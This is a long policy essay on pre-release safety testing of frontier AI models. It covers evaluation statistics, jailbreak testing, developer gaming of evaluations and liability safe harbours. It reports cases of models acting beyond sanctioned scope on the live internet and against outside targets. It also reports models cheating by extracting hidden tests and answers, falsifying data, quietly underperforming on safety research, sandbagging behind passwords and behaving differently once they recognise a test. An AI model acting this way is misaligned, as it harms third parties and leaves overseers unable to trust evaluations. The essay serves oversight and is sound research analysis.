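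UK AISI had the same trouble in tests between 25 and 28 July. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that across 122 runs of two hacking challenges, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times, sometimes against real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* puts the number of affected runs at 10, so some runs must have included more than one such action. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some.

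Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If every run had that chance of going wrong, a tester who did only ten runs would see no problem about 43% of the time. A few runs without a problem are therefore poor evidence that an environment is safe.

Zero Energy had a setup error too, which gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. The mistake made the result harder to interpret, but it didn't put any outside network at risk because UK AISI ran those tests with the internet off, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. People will keep making configuration mistakes, so it seems wise to design the environment assuming that one part will fail. It should have no route to the internet and contain no passwords that work elsewhere, and someone who can stop the run should be watching. A second person should check all this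 before the model arrives.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, and a model may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are artificial. Isolation is still worth it for dangerous tests, though it may not always contain the model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than you.

### Deciding how hard to try

UK AISI plans its experiments, has them reviewed and drafts its report before it receives the model. This saves time and stops testers from choosing a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results. The plan covers the tasks, scoring, comparisons with people or older models, and rules for elicitation. It leaves the final prompts open because testers have to adapt them to the model.

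The plan should also define exactly what counts as success. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. An official told the Associated Press that, in the same exercise, the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Evidence that a model can break into systems within hours would justify a much stronger response than evidence that it can find vulnerabilities in that time.

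Deciding how much computing time to allow is harder. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and its performance was still improving at that limit, according to The Decoder, so the result shows only the least the model can do. Testers can show whether a score is still rising by reporting it at several budgets, perhaps 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. If it has levelled off, they have some reason to think they are near the model's limit with those tools.

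Testers can also overestimate a model by adjusting their prompts until it passes the tasks they will use to score it. UK AISI avoids this by using one set of tasks to adjust the prompts and another to score the model.

### Testing hacking and biology

UK AISI's procedure has three tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying gain over earlier models, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation, with some work by outside experts. A large jump in ability leads to the deepest tier, which can include studies with human participants and takes several weeks. Run one after another, the three tiers could easily take more than 30 days.

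For hacking, the automated tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Testers then use simulated networks, because a real attack needs many steps in a row. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Testers learn more from each run if they count completed steps as well as complete successes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16.

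Testers have to build such networks long before the review. Zero Energy took five months to build, and UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and UK AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. The results show that these models can get through a small, well-protected network without help, but not that they would get past an alert security team.

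Biology takes longer to test. Automated questions can cover knowledge, and experts can spend a few days probing the model for practical advice, but threat simulations, in which novices work with and without the model, take weeks. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work by December 2025, so testers can't safely skip these simulations.

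Developers can start human studies earlier, using a proxy for the new model. Otherwise, they can compare the new model's automated scores with those of the model used in the last human study. If the new model is clearly better, the old study gives only a minimum for how much the new model might help people.

### How many runs a conclusion needs

AI models don't do the same thing every time, so one attempt shows very little. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten attempts about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as often.

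Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models reliably. GPT-5.5 solved the same simulation in two of ten attempts, far too close to the earlier Mythos Preview's three to show which is better. The newer Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten, but even that improvement could be luck. If both versions were equally able, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

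Three successes still justify requiring safeguards before officials have a precise estimate of the success rate, because an attacker can try again. If nobody notices the failed attempts, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once 97% of the time at a true success rate of 30%, and about half the time at 7%.

Failing to find something is much weaker evidence. If a model does something harmful with probability p on each run, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs the true rate could still be about 3/n:

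- Ten clean runs allow a rate of up to 26%, slightly below what the 3/n rule gives. They justify saying that the model doesn't usually do this, and very little else.
- A hundred allow 3%, which might justify a small trial in which a person approves each risky action.
- Three thousand allow 0.1%. That may be acceptable for a mistake that is cheap to correct, but across a million tasks it could still mean 1,000 serious incidents.

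The same arithmetic applies to repairs. Suppose Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and then fails all ten attempts after the developer changes it. Even if the change had no effect, the three successes in the 20 runs would all fall in the first ten about one time in ten.

These calculations treat the runs as independent and apply only to the situation the testers built. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy, but another thousand runs there would not show how well it performs on a different network. Testers usually learn more by spreading extra runs across several networks than by repeating the test on one.

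Testers can save runs by stopping early where the answer is already clear. UK AISI has released a tool that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable. But the plan has to include the stopping rule, or testers may stop when they like the result.

### Testing safeguards and behaviour

If a model has a dangerous ability, testers examine its safeguards next. UK AISI's specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round a model's safety rules in general. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But by December 2025 they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

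A rule that failed any model with a known bypass would therefore fail every model. Reviewers should instead report how long the attackers took, how skilled they were and what the bypass let them do. According to Axios, Anthropic said in the summer that it was developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure the consequences of a jailbreak.

Tests of an agent's own behaviour can give contradictory results. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, and a monitor flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. But when UK AISI tested Astra in a simulated security exercise before its public release, the model completed an attack on software outside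 the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

Both results may well be right. OpenAI's tasks were ordinary work, while UK AISI used information from earlier incidents to build situations in which models might misbehave, and ran them with Astra's blocking software switched off. The instructions also made a difference. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets. UK AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently.

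A review needs to test the model both on ordinary tasks and in deliberately tempting situations. OpenAI found about one flag in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, testers would need to run about 4,800 ordinary tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag. The tempting situations reveal problems in far fewer runs, but they don't show how common those problems will be in normal use. They also tend to resemble past failures, and UK AISI calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent open question.

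### Reporting, repair and the decision

UK AISI aims to report to developers before release. The report should give the model version tested, the effort spent, the number of runs and the range of uncertainty, so the developer can reproduce or dispute the result. The developer also needs enough examples to fix the problem, but testers should keep some back. If they hand over every successful attack, the developer can pass the retest by blocking those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

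A public version can leave out anything that would help an attacker. It can be published soon, though UK AISI published its Astra findings on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model.

Neither UK AISI's review nor the American one ends in official approval. UK AISI considers the science too immature to certify a model as safe, and the US order leaves the decision to the developer. Even so, the developer and the testers could agree beforehand on how to respond to each result. If the model shows a dangerous ability even once, release might depend on how well the safeguards hold. If the results are unclear, only trusted partners would get the model while testing continues. Without a rule for unclear results, a developer in a hurry will probably treat them as a pass. If an agent still goes beyond its instructions after a fix, the developer would delay the features that let it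 act on its own.

### Fitting the work into 30 days

The illustrative timetable below assumes that the testers have written their plan, built their isolated environment and finished any long human studies before the first day. The columns give the number of days for each step, depending on when the developer grants access.

| Step | Access on day 1 | Access on day 11 | Access on day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
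| Check access and record the version | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the elicitation and run automated tests | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Run long hacking tests, expert biology tests, and tests of safeguards and behaviour | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Report to the developer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Repair | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Retest | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Decide | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 10 |

With ten fewer days, every step except the report gets shorter. Three days may be enough to adjust a filter but not to retrain a model. Testers may also have to choose between more runs and more kinds of test.

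With only ten days, there is no time for repairs or retesting. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so four days allow two batches of runs at most. Testers could still discover a dangerous ability, because a single success is enough, but they would have far too few runs to rule one out. The fair consequence would be a limited release until the missing 20 days of work are complete, which would leave the developer little to gain from handing the model over late.

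Even in a short review, testers must record the model's version, or nobody will know which model they tested. They must also check that the test environment is isolated, because rushed work makes configuration mistakes more likely.

### Testing again after release

UK AISI suggests further tests when a developer changes a model significantly, for example by connecting it to web search or letting customers fine-tune it. Even if the developer changes nothing, a model that seemed harmless in the spring may become dangerous by the autumn because outsiders have found new jailbreaks or written better software to run it.

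Some evaluators also want testing to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, and a review in the last 30 days before release comes after much of that risk.

OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's researchers will examine models during training, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. If this succeeds, the 30-day review could begin with problems evaluators have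 already found, and its testers could spend more of their time checking whether the fixes work.

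## Preventing developers and models from gaming the tests

A review before release is only useful if the model behaves for the testers as it will for customers. Car regulators faced this problem with Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators said they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

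People at Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose. An AI developer could do something similar, but a model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Gaming by developers

A developer can train a model for a test without seeing the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. So a held-out test only partly protects against gaming if developers can get plenty of similar questions.

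Training towards a safety test can also make models safer. OpenAI built tests from its models' real failures and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. This training becomes a problem when a developer offers the same test as proof of safety, so a testing body could give more weight to tests written after training had finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies two such tests, including Respecting Warnings, which checks whether a model stops at barriers such as an "access denied" message.

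Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In one month before the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. The organisers let a few companies test variants this way without publishing every score. Singh and colleagues estimate from a simulation that picking the best of ten variants adds about 100 points to a developer's Arena score. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the contests between them. Some of the gain from picking the best variant is luck, and readers who see only one of 27 scores can't tell how much.

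Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard's organisers to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but their advice seems sound. A safety regime would also need developers to register each version before its first score. Even then, a company could build an imitation of the test and try out versions on it privately.

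A developer may have one version of a model tested and release another. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena ranking earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different version for the public to download. On a test of dangerous skills, the temptation is instead to submit a weaker version than the one in use.

Companies can underestimate the danger even without swapping anything. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, points out that companies mostly don't test versions trained to be as good as possible at one dangerous task, such as designing a biological weapon. Only OpenAI had committed to testing them, and the author couldn't tell from its published reports whether it had followed through.

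The nearest equivalent of Volkswagen's software would be a developer deliberately training a model to underperform on tests, a form of sandbagging. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training language models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models did badly on a standard test of such knowledge. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this. Testers who suspect it should fine-tune the model themselves, since a small amount of training on good answers often restores a hidden ability.

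### Models that recognise a test

Researchers usually measure test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This count is a minimum, because a model might notice a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that test awareness has already influenced the results of behaviour tests.

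Apollo found higher rates in newer models, on a different set of tests. It examined a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days before release. At a very high reasoning setting, references to being tested appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the maximum setting, they appeared in 50.6% of Astra's samples. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

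This makes good results hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo believes that, given the test awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra is aligned (behaves as its developers intend). Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as testers telling OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. That slightly overstates Apollo's view, because Apollo was judging only its own results and OpenAI had other evidence. Still, Rodriguez is right that a safety checkpoint can't be more reliable than the tests it uses.

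The same doubt applies to training that seems to make models more honest. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut from 13% to 0.4% the rate at which its o3 model secretly withheld or distorted information. It warns that part of the drop may have come from o3 getting better at recognising the tests.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how recognising tests affects a model's behaviour. According to a system card quoted on a forum page by Ivanov, the company suppressed an internal pattern associated with this recognition. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, though still less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without any such interference.

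Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in the Respecting Warnings test and in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet they respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test.

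The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The comparison covers only six models, and its test cases only approximately match the real ones, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so a test can rank models correctly even when it gives the wrong rate for each of them.

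Testers can't simply correct their results for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests at random, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of them and could double that figure to get the true rate. But they would need to know that the model recognised half the tests, and its chain of thought gives only a minimum for that share. If a model misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it, it would score 0%, and doubling the score would still give 0%.

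A model may also mistake real life for a test. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercise, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly spotted a simulation, the exercise is much weaker evidence of real danger. But UK AISI reports in the Astra system card that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly decided that parts of their environment were fake before going beyond their limits.

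### Models that hold back or cheat

A model might sandbag without any instruction from its developer. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* lists possible motives from Anthropic's 2026 risk report. For example, a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

OpenAI has found behaviour that at least resembles sandbagging. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company gave Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision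 to underperform, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. He thinks it more likely that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. That explanation is less alarming, but the behavior would distort a test of weapons-related biology just as badly, since those tasks look dubious too. OpenAI also reports that when researchers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so undetected by monitors built to catch sandbagging.

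Cheating causes a different difficulty, because testers have to decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests of its work. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

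| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model that might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with several weeks of programming when it only gamed the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

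Sol would have fallen below a regulatory threshold of 50 hours under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. The testing body should therefore choose its rule before the test and also report the results under the other rules. For a hacking test, it may also want to count successful cheating separately, since breaking into the scoring system is evidence of hacking skill.

Sol misbehaved openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If future models misbehave much less, METR may worry more, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

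### Why new questions are not enough

Replacing tests every quarter helps when models have already seen the questions, but a model can also recognise a test it has never seen. It may notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, invented data or an obstacle that looks planted. UK AISI's hacking exercise was new when Astra took it, but the model still suspected a simulation. If testers write the next edition the same way, it will contain the same kinds of clues, and stronger models will be better at spotting them. OpenAI says that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

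### Checking the version and its ordinary behaviour

Preventing a developer from swapping versions is fairly easy if inspectors can access its servers. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of the model's files when the review begins, and an inspector later computes it again from the files that serve customers. Changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint. The inspector also has to compare the instructions, tools and filters around the model, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise recommend tying each evaluation to a fixed version and setting the number of attempts in advance.

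Outsiders without such access can put fresh questions to the public model and compare its score with the tested version's, but this check is crude. With 200 questions for each version and scores around 70%, the true gap would have to be about 13 percentage points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Checking that the two versions match would not have exposed Volkswagen either, because the cars it sold ran the same software as those it submitted for testing.

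Tests that resemble ordinary use come closer to showing how a model behaves outside testing. To simulate Astra's work, OpenAI took real Codex tasks, kept each conversation up to the last step and let Astra continue from there, while another model simulated the replies from Astra's tools. When a judge model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

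Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, though that traffic came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. So the awareness of testing that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't express still could.

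Ordinary tasks also rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. OpenAI tries to address this with auditor agents, AI systems that keep altering a situation until the model under test misbehaves. With these agents, OpenAI found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it.

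Sampling real use after release would provide the most direct evidence of ordinary behaviour. It works best for common faults, because rare ones may take a long time to appear and monitors may miss them. Filters also limit the evidence, since a blocked action doesn't show what the model would have done next. If customers or their tasks change, a new model may look better only because its tasks are easier. Because sampling happens after release, when any harm has already begun, it can correct an earlier review but can't replace it. A testing body would also need the developer's help and strict privacy rules, because the conversations belong to customers.

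### Putting evaluators inside the company

Evaluators inside a company could see how many versions it tried and whether it trained a model to hide an ability. With access to a model's internals, they could also suppress its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did. METR says an ordinary review before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, signed on 16 November, give some idea of what such access involves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it. They can see selected training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove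 confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

This access is useful but well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

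Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo's team speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is serious, because evaluators can confirm the faults they find but can't vouch for what the company doesn't show them.

They also need enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

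### Contesting a secret test

A secret test that keeps changing is harder to game but also harder to dispute. A commenter on Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* used the Volkswagen case to argue that tests must be "opaque and adaptive", and added that others would call them "unaccountable and corrupt".

Developers have reason to worry about secret tests. A company that failed one with as many faulty tasks as SWE-bench Pro would have strong grounds to dispute the result, but it could not prove its case without seeing the tasks.

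Secrecy can also hide unequal treatment. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's organisers had quietly dropped 205 of 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Of those 205, 64% were open models. The researchers think some of the Arena's problems may have built up gradually, through concessions to large companies. They had to analyse two million contests to document what had happened.

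A testing body has to keep the current questions and answers secret, but little else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that private evaluators hide some or all of their process. A public regulator could at least publish its software, the number of runs, the pass mark and its rule on cheating. In Sol's case, the choice of cheating rule alone changed the result more than twentyfold.

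After the body retires an edition of the test, it could publish the questions, the answers and the results for each question. Only vetted experts would see questions on weapons-related biology. Developers and outside researchers could then look for faults, and the body would have to correct old results affected by those faults. Such challenges would come too late to help a company waiting to release a model, but they would give testers a good reason to check their questions carefully.

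If a test result is in dispute, a second tester could examine the same fingerprinted version of the model, using its own secret questions on the same skill and without knowing the first result. If the two testers disagreed, an independent panel could inspect the disputed questions in confidence. If a finding rests on a single run in which the model did something dangerous, testers could simply show the developer that run and retire the question.

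When a model is retested after an appeal, the second result shouldn't replace the first, because that would give a dangerous model another chance to pass by mistake. If such a model has a 10% chance of passing each test by mistake, and the errors are independent, allowing one appeal raises its chance of passing to 19%. Combining the evidence from both tests would be better.

Developers will rarely appeal a pass. If only they can request a review, the system will correct mistaken fails but not mistaken passes. The second tester should therefore also recheck a random sample of the models that passed.

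## Rewarding responsible developers and penalising careless ones

A fair test gives developers a reason to be careful only if the result has consequences for them. Hassabis mainly offers prestige and, later, access to the American market. Other proposals rely on lawsuits, government contracts, insurance premiums or fines. Each of these incentives encourages care only to the extent that a developer's result depends on it, and some can accidentally reward something else.

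### What a result can bring

| Consequence | How it could reward care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | A developer can't sell a model until it passes | A mistaken fail is very costly |
| Legal protection | Courts treat a verified developer more favourably | Victims may lose compensation |
| Public procurement | Agencies buy only from verified developers | Some developers have few government customers |
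| Cheaper insurance | Insurers charge verified developers less | Insurers can't yet price the risk well |
| Faster later reviews | Testers shorten some checks for developers with a good record | The developer may have changed since |
| Reputation | Customers prefer developers with good results | Customers have to know the results |
| Fines | Developers pay for breaking rules | A rich company may prefer to pay |

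Some of these rewards conflict. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, suggest lower insurance premiums for verified developers but point out that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. Complete protection from lawsuits would undermine this discount, because a developer that nobody can sue has little need for insurance.

Fines suit conduct that is easy to check, such as refusing testers access or submitting a different version from the one on sale. They also have to be large compared with what the developer saves by breaking the rules. The FRONTIER Act's fine for refusing a verifier access is up to $1 million a day, or at most $7 million a week. If giving access would delay a release worth $50 million a week, the developer would do better to refuse and pay the fine.

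A faster review is probably the easiest reward to provide. If a developer's own test results have matched the testers' results for its last three models, testers could accept more of its results for the next model and repeat only a sample of the tests. They should still run all the tests for dangerous abilities, because a careful developer's next model can be dangerous.

Ball (2025) suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that reputation may matter more to developers than an ordinary fine. He expects developers to depend on selling large-scale automation to companies, many in regulated industries, that will want a supplier they can trust. This seems plausible, but customers have to be able to find out which developers did well. They can't under the White House's voluntary review, because nobody has to publish the results.

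### Trading verification for protection from lawsuits

The main reward Ball proposes is legal protection. A tort is a wrongful act that harms someone and allows them to sue for damages. The most relevant tort is negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. If a criminal uses an AI model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims might argue that the developer was negligent in making the model so easy to misuse.

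Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, would let developers exchange outside checks for a safe harbour from such claims:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which publishes its own safety standards.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them. The body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
3. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
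4. The private body can end this protection if the developer stops complying.
5. The commission can revoke the private body's licence for negligence, which ends the protection of every developer it has certified.

The safe harbour doesn't protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. If an agent escaped from a company's internal test and defrauded strangers, the victims could still sue the company. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would apply as before.

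Ball would make developers share the consequences of a bad verifier so that they avoid any verifier known to be lenient. But a careful developer could then lose its protection because of another company's disaster. Officials might hesitate to remove protection from several companies at once, which would make the threat much weaker.

Ball would also accept weaker protection. The safe harbour could apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the limit, or for all claims, courts could use a rebuttable presumption, assuming that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. He expects some developers wouldn't join on those terms.

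Ball argues against relying on lawsuits by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster made calls on its network. Intelligence has even more uses than a phone line, so almost any misuse of an AI model might count as foreseeable, and developers could be liable for a large share of the world's crime. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them. Ball adds that only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

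The phone analogy is weaker than it looks, because phone companies don't train their lines to refuse fraudulent calls or measure how much the lines would help a fraudster. The vaccine scheme isn't a close parallel either. It pays injured people from a fund, but Ball proposes no fund for people harmed by AI misuse.

A better argument for the trade is that the risk of liability can discourage testing. If a developer tests whether its model can help with fraud and finds that it can, it has created evidence that the fraud was foreseeable, so its lawyers may prefer that it never runs the test. A safe harbour for developers that test and then act on the results would remove this reason not to test.

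Opponents made their case when California considered SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses an early version that went further than Ball's plan. Once a private body had certified an AI product, the product's developer and deployers would have had a defence against all claims of injury or property damage except those for intentional misconduct.

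The committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Businesses would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since nobody could then accuse them of causing harm on purpose. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom had told it that only a handful of organisations, including Fathom itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

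The committee mainly worried that a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required. This problem is especially serious for a technology that changes quickly. If testers renew their questions every quarter, a certificate from January provides no information about a danger that they first learn to test for in April. Until then, the threat of a lawsuit may be the developer's only financial reason to deal with that danger.

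Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* now treats protection from lawsuits as an optional extra. Developers that pass a voluntary check would earn a "gold standard" seal, and lose it if their models stopped meeting the standard. A state could add the legal protection if it thought the seal alone wasn't attractive enough to developers.

### What California kept

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but by then legislators had removed the liability trade. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the bill. Legislators first replaced the original defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified product's developer had exercised reasonable care, and later dropped the presumption too. Under the final text, the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over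 harm from an AI system.

That adds little to what developers could already argue. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the early version, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed reasonable safety standards. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear and suggests that an audit may count in a company's favour. An audit could presumably also count against a company that ignored the faults it found.

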